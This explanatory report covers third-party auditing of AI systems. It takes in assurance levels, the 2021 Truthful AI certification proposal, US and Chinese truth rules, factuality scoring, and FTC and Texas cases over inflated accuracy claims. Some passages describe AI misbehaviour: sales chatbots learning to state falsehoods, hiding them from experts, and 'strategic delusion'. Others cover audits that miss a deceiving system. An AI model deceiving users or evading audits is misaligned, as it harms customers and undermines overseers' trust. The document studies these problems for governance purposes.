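# Mandatory third-party audits of AI systems: who can verify claims of truthfulness, safety and continued compliance

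## What a third-party audit of an AI system checks

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a person or body independent of the developer and its customers examines the system or the company that built it. The auditor compares its findings with a written standard (the criterion) and reports a conclusion. Other industries have long had outside checks. Modern financial auditing dates from the nineteenth century, and aviation and food production have their own inspection regimes. AI developers adopted audits later and mostly by choice, although some laws now require them.

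The case for audits is that a developer knows how it trained and tested its model, but almost everyone else has to take its word. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that even within a company, directors and staff on other projects often cannot see whether their colleagues kept the company's safety promises. Independent auditors have become a key part of plans for governing the most capable models, but Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

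### From a slogan to a claim that someone can check

Before anyone can audit a company's claim that "Our assistant is truthful and safe," the company and the auditor have to agree on exactly what the claim means, what criterion to apply, what counts as evidence, who does the checking and what period the conclusion covers.

The hardest part of auditing a claim such as "our assistant is truthful and safe" is establishing what it means. "Our assistant" might mean a model, or the product that customers use, which also includes standing instructions, filters and tools such as web search. The same model can behave well in one product and badly in another. Developers also run many versions at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public one, so an auditor's correct findings about the flagship may not apply to the company's other versions. "Truthful" means that the assistant's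 statements are true, which differs from honesty (saying only what matches the system's own representation of the truth). "Safe" could mean several things, each of which needs its own test: that criminals get no useful help, that the assistant does not delete a user's files, that thieves cannot steal the model, or that lonely users do not come to depend on it.

The company might narrow the claim to say that version 4 of the assistant, as sold today, gives a false answer to fewer than 1 in 100 customer questions about income tax. An auditor can test that figure, though somebody still has to decide which reference work to use to judge whether an answer is false. A tester who picks the threshold after the test can make almost any result look like a pass. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) recommends that evaluators set the acceptable range before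 they run the test, and that auditors disclose their methods, assumptions and the version they examined.

Suppose an auditor draws 300 tax questions at random from real use and every answer is true. If the real error rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. The auditor learns little from this about medical questions, or about hostile users who search for a bad answer, since random sampling does not imitate such users. The finding also does not carry over to version 5, or even to version 4 with a different filter.

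Who checks an AI system matters as much as what they check. A developer that tests its own product is making a self-assessment. It has the best access to the system, but also an obvious interest in the result. A hospital that tries an AI assistant on its own patients' questions before buying it is making a customer check, which is of limited use to anyone else. A third-party auditor should have neither the developer's stake in the result nor the customer's narrow focus. Independence is a matter of degree, and Bogen judges it by whether the developer controls which systems the assessor examines, which questions the assessor may ask and what happens to the findings. By that test, an audit by an outside firm that answers only its client's questions, in a private report, is closer to self-assessment than the firm's outside status suggests, even before considering who pays for it.

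People in the field use words like "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, as Bogen complains, which causes problems because the words mean different things. An evaluation measures something, such as the assistant's 97% score on a set of test questions. An audit compares that figure and other evidence with a criterion and concludes whether the assistant met it. Certification is a judgement on a whole system, normally before use. Adjudication is a judgement on a single statement or event after someone has challenged it, for instance whether the assistant misled a particular taxpayer in March. A certified assistant can still lose an adjudication, because even a system that is right 99% of the time makes some mistakes. "Assurance", strictly, is the degree of confidence that an audit conclusion justifies.

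### Keeping the rules and being safe

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its policy requires, while a substantive audit checks whether the system is safe or truthful. A company can pass a compliance audit even if its system is unsafe or untruthful.

Homewood and colleagues draw this line for safety frameworks, the documents in which leading AI developers set out how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. A compliance review establishes whether the company adheres to its framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, are good enough for the risk. (They prefer the word "review" for voluntary checks, and keep "audit" for legal obligations and for more formal work that gives higher assurance.)

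A framework might require a company to test each major release for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to delay any release that scores above a threshold. A compliance reviewer can break that promise into controls, specific steps that either happened or did not. The reviewer can check whether the test was run, whether it was run on the version that shipped, whether the result reached someone with the power to delay the release, and whether the release was delayed if it had to be. The company can pass all of these checks even if the test is too easy to detect the danger. A company can also comply fully with an undemanding policy. If it promised only to think about safety before launch, an auditor who confirms that it did so tells the public almost nothing.

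Compliance audits are still worth having. They have a written criterion, which audits of substance mostly lack. In January 2026 there was no generally accepted set of criteria detailed enough for judging the most capable systems. Compliance audits also seem to change behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior management. The danger is that people will misread the result, for example if a press release says the product is safe when the audit found only that the company followed its policy.

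### What the auditor can see, and what everyone else must believe

An auditor's confidence depends heavily on access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model queries and read its outputs, sometimes including the written reasoning that precedes an answer. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next word. An evaluator can use these to estimate the likelihood of a dangerous answer more directly than by asking the same question hundreds of times. White-box access gives a full view of the model's internal activity and allows fine-tuning (further training), so an evaluator can try to train away a refusal and see whether the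 model had the dangerous ability all along.

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, in which an evaluator misses a dangerous capability. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators need time and information about training data, safeguards and the company's own test results. Evaluators often get only days for work that needs weeks. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

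An auditor must take on trust anything it cannot see, and so must everyone who relies on the audit. The developer's engineers produce logs and test results, and the auditor checks a sample of them. A regulator may read only the auditor's report, and the public gets a summary or a single line. If the engineers left something out and the auditor did not look there, neither the regulator nor the public is in a position to notice.

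In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood, distinguishes two jobs that assessors do. Some generate facts, for example by attacking a system to see if it breaks, and others analyse evidence generated by someone else, often the company itself. Buck suspects that outsiders will produce only a small share of the facts that matter, which leaves the analysts several steps away from them. Buck calls turning private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult. If an assessor reports that 12 of 400 attacks succeeded, readers must trust the figure but can reason about it themselves, whereas if the assessor concludes from confidential material that the safeguards look adequate, readers must trust the reasoning too.

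### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale from January 2026, grade audits by how much the auditor still takes on trust. They apply to audits of "frontier" AI, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. These audits cover the company as well as its models.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
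|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through a query interface, plus some internal documents and interviews, over weeks or a few months | Most of what the company states about itself | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, unredacted safety arguments, records of decisions and incidents, staff across departments, over months | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
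| AAL-3, high | All models in full, training data, continuous monitoring and any process the auditor chooses, over years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records down to the hardware, short-notice inspections, several independent teams, continuously | That nobody has a wholly new evasion technique and that well-studied cryptography holds | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

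An auditor could vouch for more at higher levels. At AAL-1, it might state that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, it could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rule. Audits at both levels can catch mistakes, and AAL-2 audits can also catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but neither is likely to catch a company that is determined to lie. Catching deliberate deception becomes realistic at AAL-3, where the auditor can see every major training run. AAL-4 would suit treaties between states that expect each other to cheat.

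A high assurance level does not mean that a company did well, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor. The labels for access are also imprecise. The "black-box" auditor at AAL-1 also gets output scores of the kind that Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box.

The scale's proposers recommend AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that an engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2, and that higher levels would cost several million dollars a year. Their feasibility dates also call for some caution, because the lead author, Brundage, has a stake in the idea and practice has moved slowly. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* presents a think tank meant to bring about frontier AI auditing, with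 pilot audits planned. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, found that outside evaluators had still mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which is AAL-1 at best, although company heads had by then promised some evaluators employee-like access.

Buck objects that such proposals lump together generating facts and analysing evidence, which call for different skills and perhaps different organisations. The AAL scheme partly addresses this by letting a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, though the audit then depends on more parties.

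### Why not simply publish everything?

Developers cannot safely publish all the evidence outsiders would need to judge their systems. Model weights, customer data and security plans must stay confidential, and a full account of how a company's filters stop requests for help with biological weapons would also show people how to get around them. An auditor can read such material under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the public version is accurate and the redactions reasonable. Test questions also need to be kept secret, because a developer can train a model on published ones, even by accident, and the score then partly measures memory.

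The other argument for an audit is expertise. Few hospitals or insurers could interpret a safety file of several hundred pages, and it would be wasteful for each to try when one competent audit can serve them all.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants AI systems verified against public, interpretable safety benchmarks, using standardised tools with built-in formal reasoning checks. Taylor heads the company Axiomatic AI and set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The model case is mathematics, where an OpenAI system produced new results with proofs that others could check independently, without having to trust an auditor. The approach works best for claims that can be stated precisely, and "safe for lonely teenagers" cannot yet be stated that way. Public tests can also complement confidential audits, since disclosure gives auditors definite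 claims to check.

Audits carry a risk that publishing harmless facts does not, because every outsider with deep access could leak information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They also describe how an Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. They propose safeguards common in other industries, such as logging what reviewers open, dividing their duties and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room.

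These checks assume an outside auditor and a fixed criterion, but much of the published work on AI auditing has neither. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that deal with how the parts of an AI system work together, with their users and with other systems. This is only one part of the field, the searches date from November 2024, and about two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly 75% took an internal approach. More than half of the documents named no explicit auditor role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the audits covered 33 different qualities, so two systems that each "passed an audit" might have been checked for different things.

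Davis and colleagues compared the documents with aviation certification, which requires independent auditors, a traceable process under a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system for system-level faults. They suggest that much of the shortfall arises because only developers and managers can access the data and the model, so they end up auditing their own systems.

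## The 2021 proposal to certify AI systems as truthful

Davis and colleagues found few AI audits that had both an outside auditor and an established standard. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed both for a single property, truthfulness. Seven researchers at the University of Oxford and one at OpenAI wrote the paper about a year before ChatGPT was released. At the time, the language model GPT-3 would give false answers, such as that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

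The 2021 proposal treats accidental mistakes as less worrying than falsehoods that help an AI system achieve what it was trained to do. If a company trains a sales chatbot on whatever leads to a sale, the chatbot may learn to make false statements that sell, even if nobody at the company intended it. It could also tailor its falsehoods to each customer and give accurate answers to the experts who might otherwise expose it.

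Existing laws against fraud and false advertising often require proof that someone meant to deceive or that the falsehood did harm. It is hard to establish intent for software and hard to trace the harm, so Evans and colleagues wanted a rule based only on the statement itself. They thought AI systems could meet a stricter rule than people do, partly because a company can record everything its chatbot says, whereas recording everything a person says would be intolerable.

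### Why truthfulness and not honesty

The paper defines a truthful system as one that states only what is true, an honest system as one that states only what it believes, and an undeluded system as one that believes only what is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods. A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements passes the tests for all three properties, so evaluators also have to check that a system gives useful answers.

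Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness mainly because outsiders can check it. To find out whether a hat blocks ultraviolet light, someone can measure the hat. To find out whether a chatbot was honest about the hat, someone has to establish what the chatbot believes, and it is unclear whether many systems have beliefs at all. A developer that wanted a dishonest product could build one whose internal workings nobody can interpret. (Researchers have since tried to detect lies from a model's internal activity.)

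An honesty rule also creates a bad incentive. Suppose training rewards the sales chatbot for each sale and penalises it for contradicting its own beliefs. When the truth would lose the sale, the chatbot can still earn the full reward if it comes to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion", and a developer could also cause it deliberately. A truthfulness rule removes this incentive because a false statement violates the rule whatever the system believes.

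The proposal's other argument concerns systems made of many parts. A company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that colleagues know to be false. The spokesperson has been honest, but most people would say that the company lied. Similarly, a product built from several models could mislead customers even if none of the models contradicts its own beliefs.

A truthfulness rule can be enforced only if somebody knows the right answer or can find it. If a system understands a subject better than its evaluators do, they can penalise claims they cannot verify, and lose the benefit of its knowledge, or accept those claims and let it lie freely. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a group of human experts would beat AI on almost any question, which is no longer a safe assumption. Others could check the proofs of the mathematical results that Taylor cites, but a medical prognosis doesn't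 come with a proof. An honesty check doesn't need the right answer, because it compares a statement with the system's beliefs. Evans and colleagues wanted honesty tests as a supplement because, if a system is usually truthful and always honest, its rare false statements are unlikely to be ones selected to do harm.

### One disputed statement, step by step

No system can avoid every falsehood, so the proposed standard forbids only negligent ones, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators must decide both whether a statement was too likely to be false and whether an AI system could reasonably have known that.

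Evans and colleagues give the example of a shopping chatbot that tells a customer a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet (UV) light, when it blocks only one kind, UVB. The scores below are invented to show how the test would work.

The evaluators first judge that 90% of customers would take the statement to cover all UV light, and that 10% would take it to cover only the rays that cause most sunburn, which are mainly UVB. They then score each reading for accuracy from 0 to 1, using laboratory tests and any other evidence, including evidence found after the sale. The first reading gets 0.05 and the second 0.9. The weighted score is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.14. If the minimum for product claims is 0.5, the statement is too likely to be false.

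To decide whether the false statement was also negligent, the evaluators give it, along with the information the chatbot had, to a group of benchmark AI systems trained to predict accuracy scores. If the product sheet said "UVB only", the benchmark systems might give the statement 0.2. Both scores would then be below 0.5, making the statement a negligent falsehood. If the manufacturer's sheet wrongly promised full protection, and the shop had good reason to trust it, the benchmark systems might give 0.8, and the statement would be false but not negligent.

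The test doesn't depend on how capable this particular chatbot is, because a company could then excuse a chatbot's falsehoods by deploying a weak system, or one that only seems weak. If the shop had the correct sheet but didn't give it to the chatbot, the evaluators would treat the case much as if the chatbot had "known". Blame falls on the developer or the shop, depending on which mostly caused the failure.

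Evaluators could also skip the scores and ask other shopping chatbots the same question. This is simpler, but it fails if they all make the same false claim to sell hats. With either method, the standard rises over time because newer comparison systems detect more falsehoods.

### Certifiers and adjudicators

Evans and colleagues propose that certifiers, adjudicators or both could apply the standard. The table gives their view of what each would need and how each could go wrong.

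| | Certifier | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Comprehensive access to the system before release | A record of the statement and its context |
| Technical ability needed | Judging the truthfulness of a whole system | Judging large numbers of statements |
| What gives the verdict force | People treat certified systems differently from uncertified ones | People bring many challenges, and violations lead to penalties |
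| Practical difficulty | Guaranteeing that the released system is the certified one | Gathering local evidence about the disputed statement |
| Main dangers | Blocking new designs that it cannot evaluate; requiring "brainwashed" systems | Stifling original ideas; censoring individual claims |

A certifier would want to know how often a system states negligent falsehoods and how bad the worst ones are. Measuring how often requires test conversations that resemble real ones, and many more of them as falsehoods become rarer. If automated testers behave differently from real customers, a system that is truthful in testing could still lie to customers. To find the worst falsehoods, the certifier would search for inputs that produce them. Some inputs that produce severe falsehoods will probably always exist, so Evans and colleagues suggest the more modest requirement that a system never lie to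 defend an earlier mistake. Certifiers and customers could both test this by asking follow-up questions, such as "Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?"

The certifier's hardest problem is ensuring that a company keeps using the system that was certified. A company could submit one version and sell another, or add instructions after certification that make the system push sales. In 2021 Evans and colleagues knew of no general way for a user to confirm which software was running on a remote computer without trusting part of that computer. As a fallback, they suggested auditing companies occasionally and revoking the certificate of any company caught switching.

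An adjudicator reviews real conversations, which avoids the problem of unrealistic tests. But people rarely challenge a falsehood that has fooled them, so an adjudicator that waits for complaints will miss the most successful deceptions.

Certifiers and adjudicators can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A certifier could clear a system for release and then, with users' consent, search its first few hundred real conversations for falsehoods. An adjudicator that found a serious violation could trigger a penalty or the loss of the certificate. Evans and colleagues also suggest independent testers, modeled on consumer protection bodies, that would try to provoke falsehoods from products already on sale. They would give the adjudicator cases that no customer had noticed, and would make it riskier to switch versions after certification.

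The scheme could be voluntary, with a certificate that companies display to attract customers, or compulsory for an app store, an industry or a whole country. Evans and colleagues say little about who would pay. They suggest that cheap software could settle most disputes, and that a full investigation might follow if someone, such as the company that deployed the chatbot, were willing to pay for it. Companies that could afford an investigation would then get a more careful hearing than customers who could not. Evans and colleagues presented the scheme as a first sketch and asked for small experiments in narrow areas before anyone built it at scale.

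### The danger of an official arbiter of truth

Any body with the power to declare statements false will sometimes be wrong, and some people will want to control it. Evans and colleagues take this objection seriously and raise the comparison with Orwell's Ministry of Truth themselves.

The 2021 proposal describes how capture and error could reinforce each other. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, who rule that a contested claim is false. Later judges might follow the precedent, or the institution might use AI judges that its earlier members approved. The ruling could then outlast the government that wanted it. Errors can also become entrenched without bad intent. In mid-2020, a health agency that wanted its chatbot to tell people that COVID-19 was airborne would have struggled to prove the claim to a cautious evaluator.

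The main safeguard is to let AI systems dissent, as long as they say they are dissenting. A chatbot could not flatly state that minimum wages never reduce employment, but it could say that the evidence seems to point that way and that many economists disagree. It could even suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist thinks otherwise. Evans and colleagues see it as a sign that the certification system is going wrong if an opinion is banned no matter how it is caveated.

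Under the proposal, adjudicators would also rely on evidence more than precedent, mark many rulings as provisional and, where possible, reverse penalties when a supposed falsehood turns out to be true. Several separate bodies, or a decentralised one like Wikipedia, would be harder for a single group to control, although the paper acknowledges that more bodies also raise the chance that someone captures at least one.

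These safeguards would help against honest mistakes, but they are weaker against deliberate capture, because a government that wants to control the answers can decline to adopt them. Caveats also carry a risk, since a skilled persuader can use them to sound modest while misleading people.

### Truth rules in the United States and China

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example.

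The first principle resembles the 2021 proposal, including its allowance for uncertainty, but compliance is checked very differently. Under *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), the agency that buys the model decides whether it complies, largely from the vendor's own documents. At a minimum, the vendor supplies its acceptable use rules, a summary of the model's training and test scores, user guidance and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions or the vendor's accuracy results, but it should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Agencies must also let their own staff report violations.

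This is a customer check based on a self-assessment, and no part of it requires a third-party auditor. It still has some force, because an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) wrote in a May 2026 letter that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

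The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, went further and proposed to test the models itself. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, would have let the government test a product for truthfulness at any time with its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which it would not have had to disclose. The June version kept the unannounced tests but required the government to reveal a benchmark if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a contractor (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

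Keeping the questions secret makes sense before a test, but it is harder to defend after a company fails, because the company can't show that the test was wrong. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other civil-society organisations objected to the June draft. They argued that it used terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how to measure them, and that an administration could therefore press developers to change their models for political reasons. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major issues with the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles".

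The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says formal rulemaking will follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that most of the "unbiased AI" language has been removed. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy. This moves the clause closer to a compliance standard, since a contractor can make reasonable efforts and still sell a model that gets many facts wrong. But the government kept the right to run automated tests for truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it can suspend use of a model at any time.

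The US clause monitors continued compliance better than a one-off certificate, because the government can retest the model at any time and the contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes its outputs less truthful. But its checks are less independent than those in the 2021 proposal, because one government chooses the questions, marks the answers and decides on the penalty. The clause covers only what the government buys, which limits the damage. A company that sells the same model to everyone may still adjust it to satisfy its largest customer, and AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) suggested that the executive order would encourage companies to censor their chatbots.

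That report also compared the order with China's state-driven approach. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied to services offered to the public since August 2023. An early draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text calls for effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, and the same article requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, a provider could do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, and at least 90% of a sample of answers had to be acceptable. Answers were judged mostly against a long list of banned content that began with politics. A high pass rate is therefore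 weak evidence of truthfulness, and bans on political content are the warning sign that Evans and colleagues described.

### What a factuality score measures

Testers usually measure factual accuracy in one of three ways. They ask short questions that have one agreed answer, they give the model a document and check whether the document supports its answer, or they split a long answer into separate claims and look each one up. They often use other AI models to grade the answers because people would take too long.

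Even the simplest of these tests involves a choice about what to reward. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, and markers classify each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong, and declined to answer the other 35%. Both models are long out of date, but the problem of comparing them remains. GPT-4o gave more correct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks better under the 2021 standard, because a system may always decline to answer and only false statements count against it.

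Longer answers are harder to score fairly. If the score is the share of claims that are false, a model can improve it by adding obvious truths. An average can also hide a serious falsehood among small inaccuracies. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring the badness of each claim as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger *a* puts more weight on severe falsehoods. With *a* = 1, five claims with an accuracy of 0.8 count as much as one complete falsehood. With *a* = 3, the five claims count for a total of 0.04, while the complete falsehood still counts for 1. The choice of *a* can therefore change which of two models looks more truthful.

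Such tests mostly leave out contested questions, because markers need an agreed answer. A model could do very well on dates and capital cities and still be wildly overconfident about the effects of a minimum wage. The disputes over the US rules are largely about contested questions like this, where a government's own benchmark would be hardest to defend.

Checking claims one by one also misses true statements that mislead. A chatbot selling an investment fund might correctly report the fund's three best years and leave out the seven bad ones. Evans and colleagues left this kind of deception out of their basic standard because they could not define it precisely enough to enforce. They hoped customers would uncover it by asking follow-up questions, but this works only if the customer suspects something.

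A well-calibrated system can still lie. A system is calibrated if the statements it rates as 90% likely turn out to be true 90% of the time. Suppose it assigns a probability of 90% to nine statements that are clearly true and to one that it could easily have recognised as false. Its calibration on those ten statements is perfect, but the false one could be what persuades a customer to buy.

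## Two accuracy claims that regulators tested

Evans and colleagues wanted new institutions to judge the statements that AI systems make. Consumer-protection agencies already use ordinary laws against deceptive advertising to check what companies claim about their AI systems. They can ask whether a company had good evidence for its advertisement without having to settle what counts as a falsehood in a chatbot's answer.

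Texas challenged a company's claim that its product made fewer than one severe error in 100,000, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, challenged another company's claim of 98% accuracy. Confirming the severe-error rate would have taken years of work, while disproving the 98% figure would have taken about two hours.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

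Pieces Technologies sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same threshold. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents with confidence.

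The number has no unit, so it could mean 1 in 100,000 summaries or 1 in 100,000 of the statements inside them. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so on the first reading the claim allows up to 54 summaries with a severe error. If each summary contained 20 statements, the second reading would allow up to 1,080 severe errors. "Severe" also needs a definition. A wrong drug dose presumably counts, but leaving out an allergy may not, because the omission isn't a false statement. A company that grades its own errors can also classify many of them as not severe.

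In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that these metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four Texas hospitals had the software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Texas gave no error rate of its own, so outsiders could not tell whether it suspected 2 errors in 100,000 or 2 in 100. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure.

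The two sides signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which tightens requirements for the company's marketing for five years. According to HIPAA Journal, Pieces must disclose the known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks of its products, and any misuse that makes inaccurate outputs more likely. Pieces told the journal that Texas could rescind the agreement after one year. The company paid nothing, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. A hospital that read about the settlement would learn that the attorney general doubted the company's figure, but not what the correct figure was.

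### How many checks such a claim needs

The calculation for the 300 tax questions works for a sample of any size. If an auditor checks n independent statements and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that solves this equation:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. To support an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 checks with no errors. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

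These figures assume that the checker catches every error. If the checker misses half of them, it finds errors at a rate of only p/2, and the bound doubles to 6/n. The table shows how this changes the amount of checking required, and how finding a single error changes it.

| Result | Upper bound from 300,000 checks | Checks needed to support 1 in 100,000 | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
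| No errors, and the checker misses none | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| One error, and the checker misses none | 1.6 in 100,000 | 474,000 | 15,800 |
| No errors found, but the checker misses half | 2 in 100,000 | 600,000 | 20,000 |

An auditor can estimate how many errors a checker misses by planting known errors and counting how many it finds. Using an AI checker would reduce the hours of checking, but it may miss errors made by the software that wrote the summaries if both have the same weaknesses. The test will detect this problem only if the planted errors resemble the ones the software makes.

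Even an honest company would often fail this test. If the real rate were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised maximum, a sample of 300,000 would still contain at least one severe error about 78% of the time. Errors also tend to cluster, because one misread abbreviation can spoil hundreds of summaries, so a sample from a few hospitals is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

Checking more statements does not correct for a sample that differs from real use. Suppose the software makes no errors in statements about routine admissions, which make up 80% of the work, but makes a severe error in 1 of every 1,000 statements about intensive-care patients, who make up the other 20%. The overall rate of severe errors is then 20 in 100,000, but an auditor who samples only routine admissions will find none, however many statements they check.

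Disproving the claim takes much less work than supporting it. A regulator could check 10,000 randomly chosen statements in about 333 hours. If the real rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding two or more severe errors would be about 0.5%, so finding two would be strong evidence against the claim. At a real rate of 1 in 1,000, the sample would contain about ten. A small exaggeration would probably go undetected, because at a real rate of 3 in 100,000 the regulator would most likely find no severe errors.

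### Workado and the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes advertisements in which Workado claimed 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector was trained on "blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more". From September 2023 to August 2024, the company sold unlimited use for $49 a month, mainly to people who wrote marketing copy and other everyday prose.

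Workado had not built or trained the model behind the tool. Two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje, had made the model for a bachelor's thesis and shared it on Hugging Face, a website for publishing AI models. They trained it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. It was 98.2% accurate on other abstracts of the same kind.

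The students also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy there was 74.5%, according to the FTC, and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own on the kind of text its customers submitted. The FTC's case relies on the students' results, which anyone could have looked up.

The 53.2% figure is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. In its April 2025 press release, the FTC gave 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content and said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But accuracy also depends on how often the model correctly identifies human writing. If the 74.5% comes from the same test, and people wrote half the texts, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human ones, because the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5, whereas a coin toss would have wrongly flagged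 half of them.

The coin-toss comparison is fairer for a marketer who wants to know whether a search engine will recognise AI-written copy. If 90% of the marketer's texts come from AI, the same detector is right only about 57% of the time (0.9 × 53.2 + 0.1 × 95.8). An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the company also gives the mix of AI and human texts used to calculate it.

The press release also called the students' work "independent testing". The students were independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model, so this was a self-assessment, though an unusually frank one. It was enough to show the claim was wrong because the claim was so far off. Testing the detector on 50 marketing texts, half of them AI-written, would take less than two hours at two minutes a text, and the expected result would be about 37 correct answers, where the advertisement implied 49.

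### What the Workado order demands

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 bars Workado from making any claim about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it first makes the claim and every time it repeats it. The evidence must be recent enough to meet the standards of the field. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* describes this as a duty to retest before each claim. The order is a little less strict, since a recent test could cover several advertisements, but Workado would be in breach if it kept quoting an old test while AI writing changed.

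The order also addresses the mistake that led to the case. Workado must keep its test data and protocols, a record of how it kept training data out of the tests, its reasons for thinking the test data suits the expected use, and any result that casts doubt on a claim. An auditor would ask for much the same records. The order lasts 20 years, although the routine compliance reports stop after four. FTC staff can pose as customers and can demand records on ten days' notice.

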